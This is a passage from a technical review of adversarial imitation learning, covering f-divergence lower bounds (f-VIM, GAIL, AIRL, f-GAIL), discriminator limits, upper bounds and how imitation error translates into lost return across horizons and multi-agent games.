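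The second test is a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square and some noise in the movements. Some of the expert's routes pass the centre on one side and some on the other. Ke and colleagues enumerated every policy that assigns one direction to each square and computed its exact divergences from the expert. The policy with the lowest reverse KL follows one of the expert's routes, while the policy with the lowest KL and JS goes between them.

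Ke and colleagues argue that choosing one mode is the safer way to fail, since the demonstrations already contain similar behaviour. Their argument is reasonable when the task is to get past a tree, but not when the task needs the full variety of the expert's behaviour.

### What sampling and policy gradients change

These selections use exact divergences, which a learner doesn't have. Ke and colleagues also compared sample estimates with the true values. Among the policies with the lowest 1% of estimates, the estimates were often far below the true values for KL and JS, and less so for reverse KL. They show this only in plots, without numbers. We should expect some underestimation in any group chosen this way, because selecting the lowest estimates favours policies whose divergence was underestimated.

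They suggest a further cause. Suppose we know the ratio $p/q$ exactly and average $f(p/q)$ over samples from the learner. Policy A never produces $b$, so the average omits it. The estimate is then −0.347 for KL, whose true value is infinite, and 0.042 for JS, whose true value is 0.216. For reverse KL, the estimate of 0.693 is correct. (In the appendix, they describe the missing part as infinite for JS too, but JS cannot exceed $\log 2$.) This explanation does not apply directly to the variational bound, which also averages over expert samples, half of which are $b$.

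Finally, Ke and colleagues trained policies with continuous parameters by policy gradient. Of the reverse KL, KL and JS versions, only the reverse KL version settled on one of the expert's modes in both environments. Because these policies give every action a positive probability, their exact reverse KL against an expert who never chooses $c$ is infinite, so only the discriminator's finite estimates can have guided the training.

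On the larger simulated robots, the plain algorithms learned very slowly and got stuck at saddle points. Ke and colleagues made them converge reliably by mixing the true reward, with a weight of 20%, into the discriminator's reward. Reverse KL then reached higher returns than JS on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and about the same on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker. These results are weak evidence about imitation, since an imitator would not have the true reward. They also don't show how the divergences handle multiple modes, because the experts were reinforcement learning policies with only one way of doing each task.

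### Two lower bounds in a row

Ke and colleagues would ideally match whole trajectories. They call f-VIM's objective a double lower bound, because it is two steps below that goal. For tasks with a fixed number of steps $N$, let $P_\tau$ and $Q_\tau$ be the distributions over trajectories, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the average state-action distributions over the $N$ steps, without discounting. Then

$$D_f(P_\tau,Q_\tau) \;\ge\; D_f(P,Q) \;\ge\; \sup_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[T]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f^{\ast}(T)]\big).$$

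For KL, the chain rule gives the first difference exactly. Draw a trajectory $\tau$, then pick one of its $N$ pairs $x$ at random. Given the trajectory, the choice of $x$ works the same way for the expert and the learner, so the KL divergence between the joint distributions of $\tau$ and $x$ is just KL$(P_\tau,Q_\tau)$. Splitting the joint divergence in the other order gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\tau,Q_\tau)-\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\tau(\cdot\mid x),\,Q_\tau(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

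The right-hand side measures how much the expert and learner differ in how they reach the same pair and how they continue from it. Ke and colleagues give a similar formula for every $f$, but their proof replaces $f(uv)-f(v)$ with $f(u)$, which is valid when $f$ is a logarithm but not in general.

The difference can be large. If both policies depend only on the current state, the environment's probabilities cancel and

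$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\tau,Q_\tau)=N\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This is $N$ times the objective of behavioural cloning. In the earlier two-action example (0.75 against 0.25 for the first action), the state-action KL is 0.549 however long the task is, while the trajectory KL after 50 steps is 27.5.

However, averaging over time cannot make such a learner look perfect. If $P = Q$, the two policies agree in every state they visit, so their trajectories have the same distribution. Averaging can produce a false zero only when the expert has a memory. For example, an expert who chooses a side at random and keeps to it for two steps has the same average behaviour as a learner who chooses afresh at each step, but the trajectory KL between them is $\log 2$. The limited discriminator can produce a false zero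 even when neither policy has a memory.

### Why reverse KL is hard to bound tightly

The best $T$ for reverse KL is $-q/p$, which has no lower limit. For a pair that accounts for 40% of the learner's visits and 0.1% of the expert's, it is −400, compared with −5.0 for KL and −2.7 for JS. A network can avoid such large numbers by computing the logarithm of $q/p$, but the bound still contains the average of $q/p$ under the expert, which a few rare samples dominate. With 1,000 independent expert pairs, there is a 37% chance that this pair never appears. If it doesn't, the discriminator can lower $T$ there without limit, and the estimated bound is infinite. Ke and colleagues warn that estimating the best $T$ may take exponentially many samples.

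The same discriminator error also has a very different effect on different divergences. The tangent picture gives the contribution of one pair to the gap when the discriminator's estimate of $p/q$ is wrong:

| Pair | True ratio | Estimate | KL | JS | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.001$, $q=0.4$ | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 1.086 |
| $p=0.4$, $q=0.001$ | 400 | 10 | 1.086 | 0.017 | 0.035 |

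In both rows, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 40. Reverse KL is sensitive to errors where the learner goes and the expert rarely does, while KL is sensitive to errors where the expert goes and the learner rarely does. Changing $f$ therefore changes which errors count most in training a limited discriminator.

### Output activations

Each conjugate $f^{\ast}$ accepts only certain values of $T$, so f-VIM passes the network's output $v$ through an activation function that keeps $T$ in the allowed range. It uses $T=v$ for KL and $T=-e^v$ for reverse KL, both taken from earlier work on GANs. The resulting rewards are $e^{v-1}$ and $-1-v$, and neither has an upper bound. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, report that with these activations the policy gradients exploded and the runs failed in all their environments.

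They solve this by choosing the reward function first. They set the reward to $r(v)$, a sigmoid with values between 0 and 1, and use $T=(f^{\ast})^{-1}(r(v))$, so the large numbers appear only in the discriminator's loss. This change made training stable, but it also restricts the discriminator.

For reverse KL, $T$ now lies between about −0.37 and −0.14, but a perfect match requires $T=-1$. The discriminator can represent only ratios $p/q$ between $e$ and $e^2$ (about 2.7 and 7.4). For any learner where no ratio exceeds $e$, the best reward is as close to 0 as possible at every pair, and the bound is −0.37. If the expert takes the first of two actions 75% of the time, every learner that takes it between 28% and 90% of the time gets this bound. The restriction is milder for the other divergences. The discriminator can represent ratios below 1 for KL and below 1.7 for JS, and the bound for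 total variation is exactly half its usual value.

Arumugam and colleagues nevertheless found near-optimal final policies with all four divergences on Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, using 20 demonstrations. The choice of $f$ affected the course of learning more than the final policy. It mattered more when the demonstrations contained states but no actions, although no single divergence was best on every task. A good return evidently did not require a tight bound on reverse KL. The discriminator took a fixed number of steps in each round, which may have kept it from reaching the flat solution.

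### Inserting the estimated ratio into the divergence

Ghasemipour and colleagues extend GAIL to other divergences with a framework called f-MAX. They show that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an existing method that uses the discriminator's logit as the reward, minimises the reverse KL divergence if the discriminator is ideal. The logit is then $\log(p/q)$, and its average under the learner is minus the reverse KL. Their own variant, FAIRL, changes the reward so that its average under the learner is minus the forward KL.

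AIRL and FAIRL train the discriminator with GAIL's classification loss, then use its ratio estimate to calculate a different divergence. The resulting estimate may not be a lower bound. In the two-action example, where the reverse KL is 0.549, an underconfident discriminator that outputs 0.60 and 0.40 gives an estimate of 0.203, while an overconfident one that outputs 0.95 and 0.05 gives 1.472. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose this approach partly because lower-bound estimates of KL can be far below the true value, but they know of no formal guarantee for the estimates it produces.

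They compared the methods on four robots with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. These are the average returns with four:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL (reverse KL) | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

Cloning and FAIRL both minimise a forward KL, so the direction of the divergence can't explain why their results differ. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute the difference to FAIRL matching the expert's states as well as its actions. Cloning's objective is proportional to the trajectory KL, which is higher up the chain of lower bounds, yet it gives far worse policies here. Cloning also learns only from recorded states, whereas FAIRL can train by interacting with the environment. As in the robot experiments of Ke and colleagues, the experts were trained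 policies, so the comparison does not test behaviour with several modes.

Ghasemipour and colleagues needed a separate method for forward KL because, they say, the f-MAX reward provides no signal for it. With an ideal discriminator, that reward is $p/q$, and its average under the learner is always 1. But the policy step holds the reward fixed. In the two-action example the rewards are 3 and 1/3, and the higher reward goes to the action that the learner takes too rarely. Arumugam and colleagues trained policies with the forward KL bound, though they used their bounded reward and did not train the discriminator fully.

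### Does another f help a limited discriminator?

Return to the three actions and place them on a line, with $a$ at −1, $c$ at 0 and $b$ at 1. If the discriminator's logit is linear in this position, as in the steering example, the bounds are:

| Policy | KL bound | JS bound | Reverse KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three bounds are tight for A and zero for M, whose average position equals the expert's, so minimising any of them selects M. Exact reverse KL would rule out M because M's visits to $c$ make the divergence infinite, but this discriminator can't detect those visits.

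Liu and colleagues' argument for linear discriminators shows a limit on what changing $f$ can do. The bound never exceeds the largest difference, over functions $T$ in the discriminator class, between the average of $T$ under the expert and under the learner. If every function in the class has the same average under both, the bound is zero for every $f$, so changing $f$ cannot reveal any remaining difference between them. Changing $f$ can still alter the ranking of learners whose differences from the expert the class does detect.

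This applies even if the algorithm learns $f$. In *f-GAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) represent $f^{\ast}$ by a neural network that is convex in its input. After each update, they shift $f^{\ast}$ so that $f^{\ast}(t)\ge t$, with equality at some point, as the condition $f(1)=0$ requires. The discriminator step updates $T$ and $f^{\ast}$ together to raise the bound. They argue that the largest divergence leaves the learner the most room to improve.

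As written, this maximum has no limit, because multiplying $f$ by ten gives another valid $f$ and a divergence ten times as large. For a fixed $T$, the objective is largest when $f^{\ast}(t)=t$ at every value $T$ takes, and it then reduces to a difference of averages. Full maximisation would therefore turn f-GAIL into an integral probability metric (IPM), with an infinite value unless something limits the size of $T$. Zhang and colleagues take outputs near the point where $f^{\ast}(t)=t$ as a sign that the learner is close to the expert, but the discriminator step pushes $f^{\ast}$ towards that line at the learner's outputs whether or not the learner is close.

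In experiments on six tasks, f-GAIL usually had the highest return. On Walker with four demonstrations it scored 4,448, compared with 3,577 for f-VIM with reverse KL and 2,728 for GAIL. Exceptions included Hopper with four demonstrations, where cloning did better, and HalfCheetah with 25, where AIRL did. The learners on Walker had one million steps of practice, whereas Ho and Ermon gave GAIL 25 million. With 25 demonstrations, GAIL reached 67% of the expert's return in these experiments but slightly exceeded the expert in the original ones. The advantage of f-GAIL may therefore be faster learning rather than a better final match.

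### Upper bounds with an expert who answers questions

With an upper bound, a low score would guarantee a low divergence. Ke and colleagues point out that recordings alone cannot provide a useful upper bound for reverse KL. However many pairs we have, the learner might still visit a pair that the expert never visits, so the only upper bound we can guarantee is infinity.

The situation improves if the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state. Exchanging expert and learner in the formula for trajectory KL gives

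$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_\tau,P_\tau)=N\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s)}\right]\;\le\; N\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s)}-1\right].$$

The inequality uses $\log u\le u-1$. The states come from the learner's own runs, and the expert labels them with actions. Only the ratio of action probabilities is unknown. This ratio may be much simpler than $q/p$ because it doesn't involve how often each policy reaches the state. The upper bound can be loose. For one decision in the two-action example, it is 1.333, while the true value is 0.549.

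Ke and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates this ratio from the two sets of actions, uses it as a cost, and trains a classifier on all the data collected so far. They prove that at least one of the resulting policies has a small reverse KL divergence if the ratio estimates are accurate and the policy class is rich enough. The guarantee also requires the expert to take every action in every state with some fixed minimum probability, so it does not cover their own example with the tree. Their analysis of the estimates assumes that the function class contains the true ratio, which is essentially the assumption that makes the lower bound tight.

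The factor $N$ also means that these bounds guarantee a close match only when the average error is small. For total variation, the distance between trajectory distributions is at most $N$ times the average distance between the action probabilities in the learner's states. Ke and colleagues use this to analyse DAgger, an older method that repeatedly asks the expert to label the states the learner reaches. If a learner leaves the road on the first of 100 steps and afterwards acts exactly as the expert would in its place, its average action error is 1%, but its trajectories never match the expert's, and the bound is 1, the maximum total variation.

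### A penalty for leaving the previous policy

Arenz and Neumann obtain an upper bound without asking the expert anything, by assuming that the density ratio for the previous learner is known. Let $Q'$ be the learner's distribution when the discriminator was trained, with density $q'$ and policy $\pi'$. For a new learner $Q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=-\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q'}\right]+\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q').$$

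The last term is at most the KL divergence between whole trajectories, by the inequality that made f-VIM's objective a double lower bound. Here it works in the learner's favour:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\;\le\;-\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q'}\right]+N\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

The two sides are equal if the policy doesn't change. Any policy that lowers the right-hand side therefore has a lower reverse KL divergence than the previous one, however large the step. Ordinary adversarial training has no such guarantee, because the discriminator's reward can become misleading once the policy differs from the one used to train the discriminator. Arenz and Neumann call their approach non-adversarial because both steps now serve the same goal.

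Their published objective gives the penalty too little weight. Their tasks are discounted, so the factor $N$ should become $1/(1-\gamma)$, but they print a weight of 1, and the guarantee fails. Suppose a road divides at the first of ten steps and offers no further choices. The expert goes left 75% of the time and the previous learner 50%. If the new learner always goes left, the objective with weight 1 improves from 0.144 to −0.336, while the true reverse KL rises from 0.144 to 0.288. With a weight of 10, the right-hand side equals the reverse KL and is smallest when the new learner goes left 75% of the time.

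Arenz and Neumann also show that AIRL's policy step optimises their objective, and they conclude that AIRL can take large steps safely. This conclusion doesn't follow, because AIRL also uses the weight of 1. Large steps can still work in practice. On HalfCheetah, their offline method took 10,000 policy updates per round, while the adversarial method they compared it with worked best with one. The offline method appeared to perform better on the four robots they tested.

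Even with the right weight, the guarantee requires the exact ratio $p/q'$. A limited discriminator only approximates this ratio, and its average error under the new learner can have either sign, so the right-hand side may no longer be an upper bound. With a linear logit and policy M as the previous learner, the estimated log ratio is zero for all three actions. The reward then favours no action over another, while the penalty discourages any move away from M, so the learner keeps hitting the tree 44% of the time.

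## When the gap costs the learner reward

A large gap doesn't necessarily cost the learner anything. The return depends on one function of the state-action pair, the true reward, and two occupancy measures can differ in many ways that leave its average unchanged. Let $J_P$ and $J_Q$ be the expert's and learner's returns under a reward function $r(x)$. Each return is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward, so

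$$J_P - J_Q = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a learner that earns 0.01 less per step on average loses 1 unit of return. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the difference in average reward is at most $2R_{\max}$ times the total variation distance. Xu and colleagues combine this with the inequality between total variation and JS to get

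$$J_P - J_Q \le \frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)}.$$

GAIL's score is only a lower bound on JS, so in general we can't substitute it for JS here. We can if the discriminator can represent the reward.

### Rewards that the discriminator can represent

Let the logit be linear, $\ell(x) = w\cdot\varphi(x)$, where the feature vector $\varphi(x)$ has Euclidean norm at most $F$ for every pair $x$. Let $\Delta = \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]$ be the difference between the average features under $P$ and $Q$.

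1. The logarithms of $D$ and $1-D$ are $\pm\ell/2 - \log(2\cosh(\ell/2))$. The score is therefore
$$B = \tfrac14\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\big) - \mathbb{E}_M\big[\log\cosh(\ell/2)\big].$$
2. Since $\log\cosh y \le y^2/2$, the last average is at most $\mathbb{E}_M[\ell^2]/8$, which is at most $\lVert w\rVert^2F^2/8$. So $B \ge \tfrac14\, w\cdot\Delta - \tfrac18\lVert w\rVert^2F^2$.
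3. The right-hand side is largest at $w = \Delta/F^2$, which gives
$$\text{bound} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{8F^2}.$$

If the reward is $\theta\cdot\varphi(x)$ plus a constant, the difference in average reward is $\theta\cdot\Delta$, and so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\big| \;\le\; \lVert\theta\rVert\,F\,\sqrt{8\times\text{bound}}.$$

The gap doesn't appear in this inequality, so a low bound guarantees a small loss of reward even though the discriminator may miss nearly all of the JS divergence.

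The class must include the weights used in step 3. Because $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is at most $2F$, weights of length up to $2/F$ are enough. The logits then stay between −2 and 2, so the discriminator's outputs need only range from 0.12 to 0.88. If the class limits the length to some $W$ below $\lVert\Delta\rVert/F^2$, step 2 gives a bound of at least $W\lVert\Delta\rVert/8$, and the difference in average reward is at most $8\lVert\theta\rVert/W$ times the bound. The result also requires the discriminator to reach the best score in its class, so it doesn't cover a partly trained discriminator.

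The same steps work for any discriminator class, including neural networks, that contains every logit of the form $a + t\,r(x)$. Using only these logits gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\big| \;\le\; \sigma_M(r)\,\sqrt{8\times\text{bound}},$$

where $\sigma_M(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the mixture $M$. This is at most $R_{\max}$, so the inequality of Xu and colleagues remains true, with the same constant, when the bound replaces JS.

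### The steering example again

In the steering example, a linear logit gives a bound of zero and a gap of 0.275. If the reward is a multiple of $x$, the learner loses nothing, because its average $x$ equals the expert's. With the same policies, discriminator and gap, the learner loses 0.7 per step if the reward is $x^2$, which is 1 for either turn and 0 for steering at the tree.

Richer discriminators do give a guarantee for $x^2$:

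| Logit | Bound | Gap | Largest loss of $x^2$ the bound allows | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+bx$ | 0 | 0.275 | no guarantee | 0.70 |
| $a+v\tanh(bx+c)$ | 0.082 | 0.193 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| $a+bx+cx^2$ | 0.275 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The single tanh unit gives as good a guarantee as the tight bound, despite its large gap. It cannot represent $x^2$, but $x^2$ is the sum of an indicator for right turns and one for left turns, and a steep unit can approximate either. The bound limits the loss on each indicator to 0.36, close to the true loss of 0.35.

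Xu and colleagues turn this idea into a general theorem for the neural net distance $d_{\mathcal D}$. They suppose that the reward is a constant plus a weighted sum of discriminators, $r = c_0 + \sum_i c_i D_i$, and define the compatible coefficient $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}$ as the smallest possible value of $\sum_i|c_i|$. Each discriminator's average differs between $P$ and $Q$ by at most $d_{\mathcal D}(P,Q)$, so

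$$J_P - J_Q \le \frac{\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\; d_{\mathcal D}(P,Q).$$

Their Theorem 2 replaces the distance with the finite-sample estimate from their Lemma 2. Adding discriminators gives more ways to build the reward, which can lower the coefficient, but it also raises the estimation error. If the reward is outside the span of the discriminator class, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

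Many rewards will be only approximately in the span. If the closest function in the span differs from $r$ by at most $e$ at any pair, the remainder can add at most $2e$ times the total variation distance to the loss per step. For $x^2$ and a linear discriminator, the closest function is the constant 1/2, so $e = 0.5$. The total variation distance is 0.7, so the limit is also 0.7, which is exactly what the learner loses. A low score does not rule out a large total variation distance, so the gap affects the return through the part of the reward that the class cannot represent.

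### How the loss grows with the length of the task

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. In the adversarial guarantees above it appears once. For behavioural cloning, Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee in which it appears squared:

$$J_P - J_Q \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

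TV is the total variation distance between the action probabilities. One factor converts average reward into return, and the other accounts for the fact that a wrong action can lead to states where the learner keeps losing reward.

In the example, the agent makes a single decision, after which it earns either 1 at every step or −1 at every step, forever. The expert makes the better choice 90% of the time and the learner 85%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the learner's expected return is 9.9 lower than the expert's. The decision accounts for only 1% of the expert's discounted time, so the average difference in action probabilities is 0.0005, and the cloning guarantee limits the loss to $2\times0.0005/0.01^2 = 10$. The occupancy measures differ by 0.05, so the adversarial guarantee gives the same limit, $2\times0.05/0.01 = 10$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 makes cloning's measured error ten times smaller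 and the loss about ten times larger.

Both guarantees are nearly exact here. Xu and colleagues state theirs with the square root of the KL divergence instead of total variation. They describe that version as tight too, but in this example it allows a loss of about 295.

In their experiments, each method had three expert trajectories. The table gives the learned policies' discounted returns as a percentage of the expert's.

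| Task | Method | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Cloning | 38 | 27 | 13 |
| HalfCheetah | GAIL | 18 | 49 | 81 |
| Hopper | Cloning | 99 | 56 | 18 |
| Hopper | GAIL | 95 | 95 | 98 |
| Walker | Cloning | 105 | 71 | 32 |
| Walker | GAIL | 99 | 98 | 92 |

Behavioural cloning gets steadily worse as the horizon lengthens, while GAIL mostly does not. The theory doesn't explain why GAIL does so badly on HalfCheetah at the shortest horizon.

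*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) qualifies the quadratic result. It proves that, for a deterministic expert in a finite policy class $\Pi$, cloning from $n$ complete trajectories loses at most a constant times

$$R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. As a fraction of $R$, this does not depend on the number of steps unless the policy class grows with it. Longer trajectories give more chances to err but also contain more recorded actions to learn from, and the two effects cancel. The quadratic result instead holds the error per step fixed as the task gets longer. If training stops with an average error of $\epsilon$ per step, the loss can still be as large as $R\epsilon$ times the number of steps.

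### Matching rewards or matching action values

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, classify imitation methods by the functions whose averages (moments) they match. One option is to match possible rewards, as GAIL and the linear methods do. The other is to match action values. The action value $V^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from now on if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy $\pi$. For a task of $N$ steps without discounting, the difference in return is

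$$J_P - J_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big(V^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[V^{\pi}(s_t,a)\big]\Big),$$

where the states and actions come from the expert's runs. A second version uses the learner's runs and the expert's action values:

$$J_P - J_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}\big[V^{\pi_E}(s_t,a)\big]-V^{\pi_E}(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

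The true reward and its action values are unknown, so in each case a discriminator searches a class of candidate functions for the one with the largest difference. Suppose training reduces this difference to $\epsilon$ per step, with all functions scaled to the same range.

| Functions matched | What the learner needs | Loss of return, at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | recordings and the environment | $\epsilon N$ |
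| Learner's action values | recordings only | $\epsilon N^2$ |
| Expert's action values | the environment and an expert who answers questions | $\epsilon h N$ |

An action value can be $N$ times as large as a reward, so scaling it down can make errors look $N$ times smaller. Behavioural cloning belongs in the second row and DAgger in the third. Swamy and colleagues give examples in which the losses in the first two rows occur. Each guarantee holds only if the class contains the true reward or the corresponding action values. Action values are usually harder to represent because they also depend on the environment and on a policy.

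These are worst cases. With 25 demonstrations, behavioural cloning came close to the expert on two tasks, scoring 2,083 to the expert's 2,154 on a version of HalfCheetah and 2,526 to the expert's 2,585 on Ant.

The constant $h$ in the last row measures moment recoverability. A problem is $h$-recoverable if, for every candidate function $g$ for the expert's action values and every state and action,

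$$\big|\,g(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_E}[g(s,a')]\,\big| < h.$$

Roughly, $h$ is the number of steps the expert would need to recover from the worst possible mistake. If a car drifts out of its lane and the expert can steer back in one step, $h$ is about 1, and the third row is as good as the first. If the car goes over a cliff, $h$ is about $N$, and the third row is as bad as the second. $h$ depends on the candidate functions as well as on the expert, because a mistake that is permanent under one reward may not matter under another.

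Unrecoverable mistakes still do harm when the learner matches rewards. Suppose a learner has a 0.1% chance at each step of falling into a state it can't leave, where it loses 1 unit of reward per step. Over 100 steps it loses 4.8 on average, and over 200 steps 18.6, nearly four times as much. The guarantee in the first row still holds, because the average reward per step also drops, from 0.048 below the expert's to 0.093 below. To keep $\epsilon$ constant in a longer task, the learner has to make such mistakes less often.

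Matching rewards, the approach in the first row, can also require more computation than matching action values. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 steps, a learner matching rewards may have to search about a million paths, while a learner matching action values chooses between two actions at each of 20 given states.

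### Rewards that depend on something hidden

The return-difference identity requires the reward to be a function of $x$. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022), the reward also depends on something that only the expert can see. One problem in the paper has five levers, one of which is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which one, but the learner has to work it out from feedback after each pull, and that feedback is sometimes wrong.

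A policy trained only on recordings learns that earlier pulls are a good guide to the correct lever, which is true when the expert makes them. It then treats its own first guess as an equally good guide. In some settings, it kept pulling the same random lever for 2,000 steps and was right in one episode out of five. Learners that account for having made the early pulls themselves matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The paper proves a similar result for methods that practise in the environment, if the learner can identify the hidden information and recover from early mistakes.

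A learner that picks a lever at random and keeps pulling it has the same distribution of pulls as an expert who never errs, even though the learner is wrong 80% of the time. A discriminator given only the pulls therefore has a bound of zero and no gap. Adding the feedback to its input means it can distinguish the learner from the expert, because the expert gets positive feedback more often if the feedback is usually right.

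### Guarantees that depend on the size of the reward class

Newer theory treats the discriminator class directly as a set of possible rewards. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, propose an algorithm that learns a model of the environment. In each round, it chooses a reward that separates the expert from the learner's earlier policies, then plans a policy for that reward using the most favourable model consistent with the data it has collected. It aims to minimise the learner's largest loss of return under any reward in a class $\mathcal R$, so it does not need to estimate $\log(p/q)$.

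Li and colleagues assume that $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward and scale the total reward per episode to lie between 0 and 1. To bring the largest loss below $\epsilon$, the number of expert trajectories the algorithm needs is of order

$$\frac{v\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{\epsilon},$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here $v$ is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in the class. The corresponding result for cloning contains $\log|\Pi|$, the logarithm of the number of policies. With 100 states and four actions there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, whose logarithm is 139, while for a class of 1,000 rewards it is 6.9. If $\mathcal R$ contains only one reward, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations at all.

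The comparison can also favour cloning. If the expert is deterministic but the environment is random, halving $\epsilon$ doubles the number of demonstrations in the cloning guarantee and roughly quadruples it in the adversarial one. Cloning only has to copy the expert's actions, while the adversarial method has to estimate averages that vary with the environment's randomness. Li and colleagues also construct a problem in which every imitation algorithm needs on the order of $v/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations, so their result can be improved by at most a factor of about $\log|\mathcal R|$.

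A small discriminator class can therefore be an advantage for imitation. It leaves a larger gap, but as long as it contains the true reward, it needs fewer demonstrations to guarantee the return. The experiments don't isolate this effect. With 64 demonstrations on Humanoid, the new method scored 5,816, GAIL 1,614 and the expert 5,885. But the new method also learns a model of the environment, and its practical version uses neural networks for which the paper proves no such guarantee.

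### Several experts in a game

With several agents, even a perfect match may not be enough. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) study experts who play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. The paper measures a learned set of policies by its Nash gap, the most any one player could gain from such a change.

They prove that the learned policies can match the experts' occupancy measure exactly and still have a Nash gap proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the worst possible order. Every f-divergence is then zero, so the variational bound does not cause the Nash gap. The recordings contain only states that occur when everyone plays the equilibrium. If one player deviates, the game can reach states that the experts never visited, where the learned policies may do anything. A bad response can give the deviating player a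 high reward at every later step. If the experts visit every state, an exact match reproduces their policies everywhere and the Nash gap is zero.

Even then, matching only the states isn't enough to guarantee the experts' reward. Bergerault and colleagues give an example of a cooperative game with three states, in which two learned policies together visit each state exactly as often as the experts do but earn an average of −1 per step instead of 2/3. With a discriminator given only the states, the lower bound would be zero here.

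When the match is only approximate, computing the best Nash gap consistent with a given matching error is, in general, at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, even when the whole game is known. However, if each expert's policy is the best one whatever the other players do, the Nash gap is at most $2n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $n$ is the number of players and $\epsilon$ is the average cloning error.

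### Nobody knows the true reward class

People often use imitation learning because they can't write down the reward, so a guarantee that assumes the reward is in the discriminator class may seem to require knowledge they don't have. They also can't use recordings to check that assumption, because the steering learner's bound is zero whether the true reward is $x$ or $x^2$.

However, this assumption is weaker than the one needed for a tight bound. The class only has to represent one fixed function, $r$, or build it from a few discriminators, whereas a tight bound throughout training requires it to represent $\log(p/q)$, which changes with every policy update. The designer also doesn't need to know the reward, only a set of features it might depend on. In Li and colleagues' result, doubling the number of candidate rewards adds only 0.69 to $\log|\mathcal R|$.

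Swamy and colleagues (2021) give an example of how partial knowledge can help. In a simulated forest, an expert steered a drone around trees, passing them on either side. DAgger learned the average of the expert's actions and flew into the first tree. A discriminator-based method got much further into the forest using two features, a warning of an imminent crash and the absolute change in heading. Like $x^2$ in the steering example, the absolute change is large for a turn in either direction. The designer had to know that avoiding trees mattered and the side did not, but didn't need to know how much reward each metre was worth.

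The expert's own action probabilities may also supply a suitable function. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the fact that $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ can stand in for the true reward. This works if the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. For such an expert,

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s) = r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[U(s')]-U(s),$$

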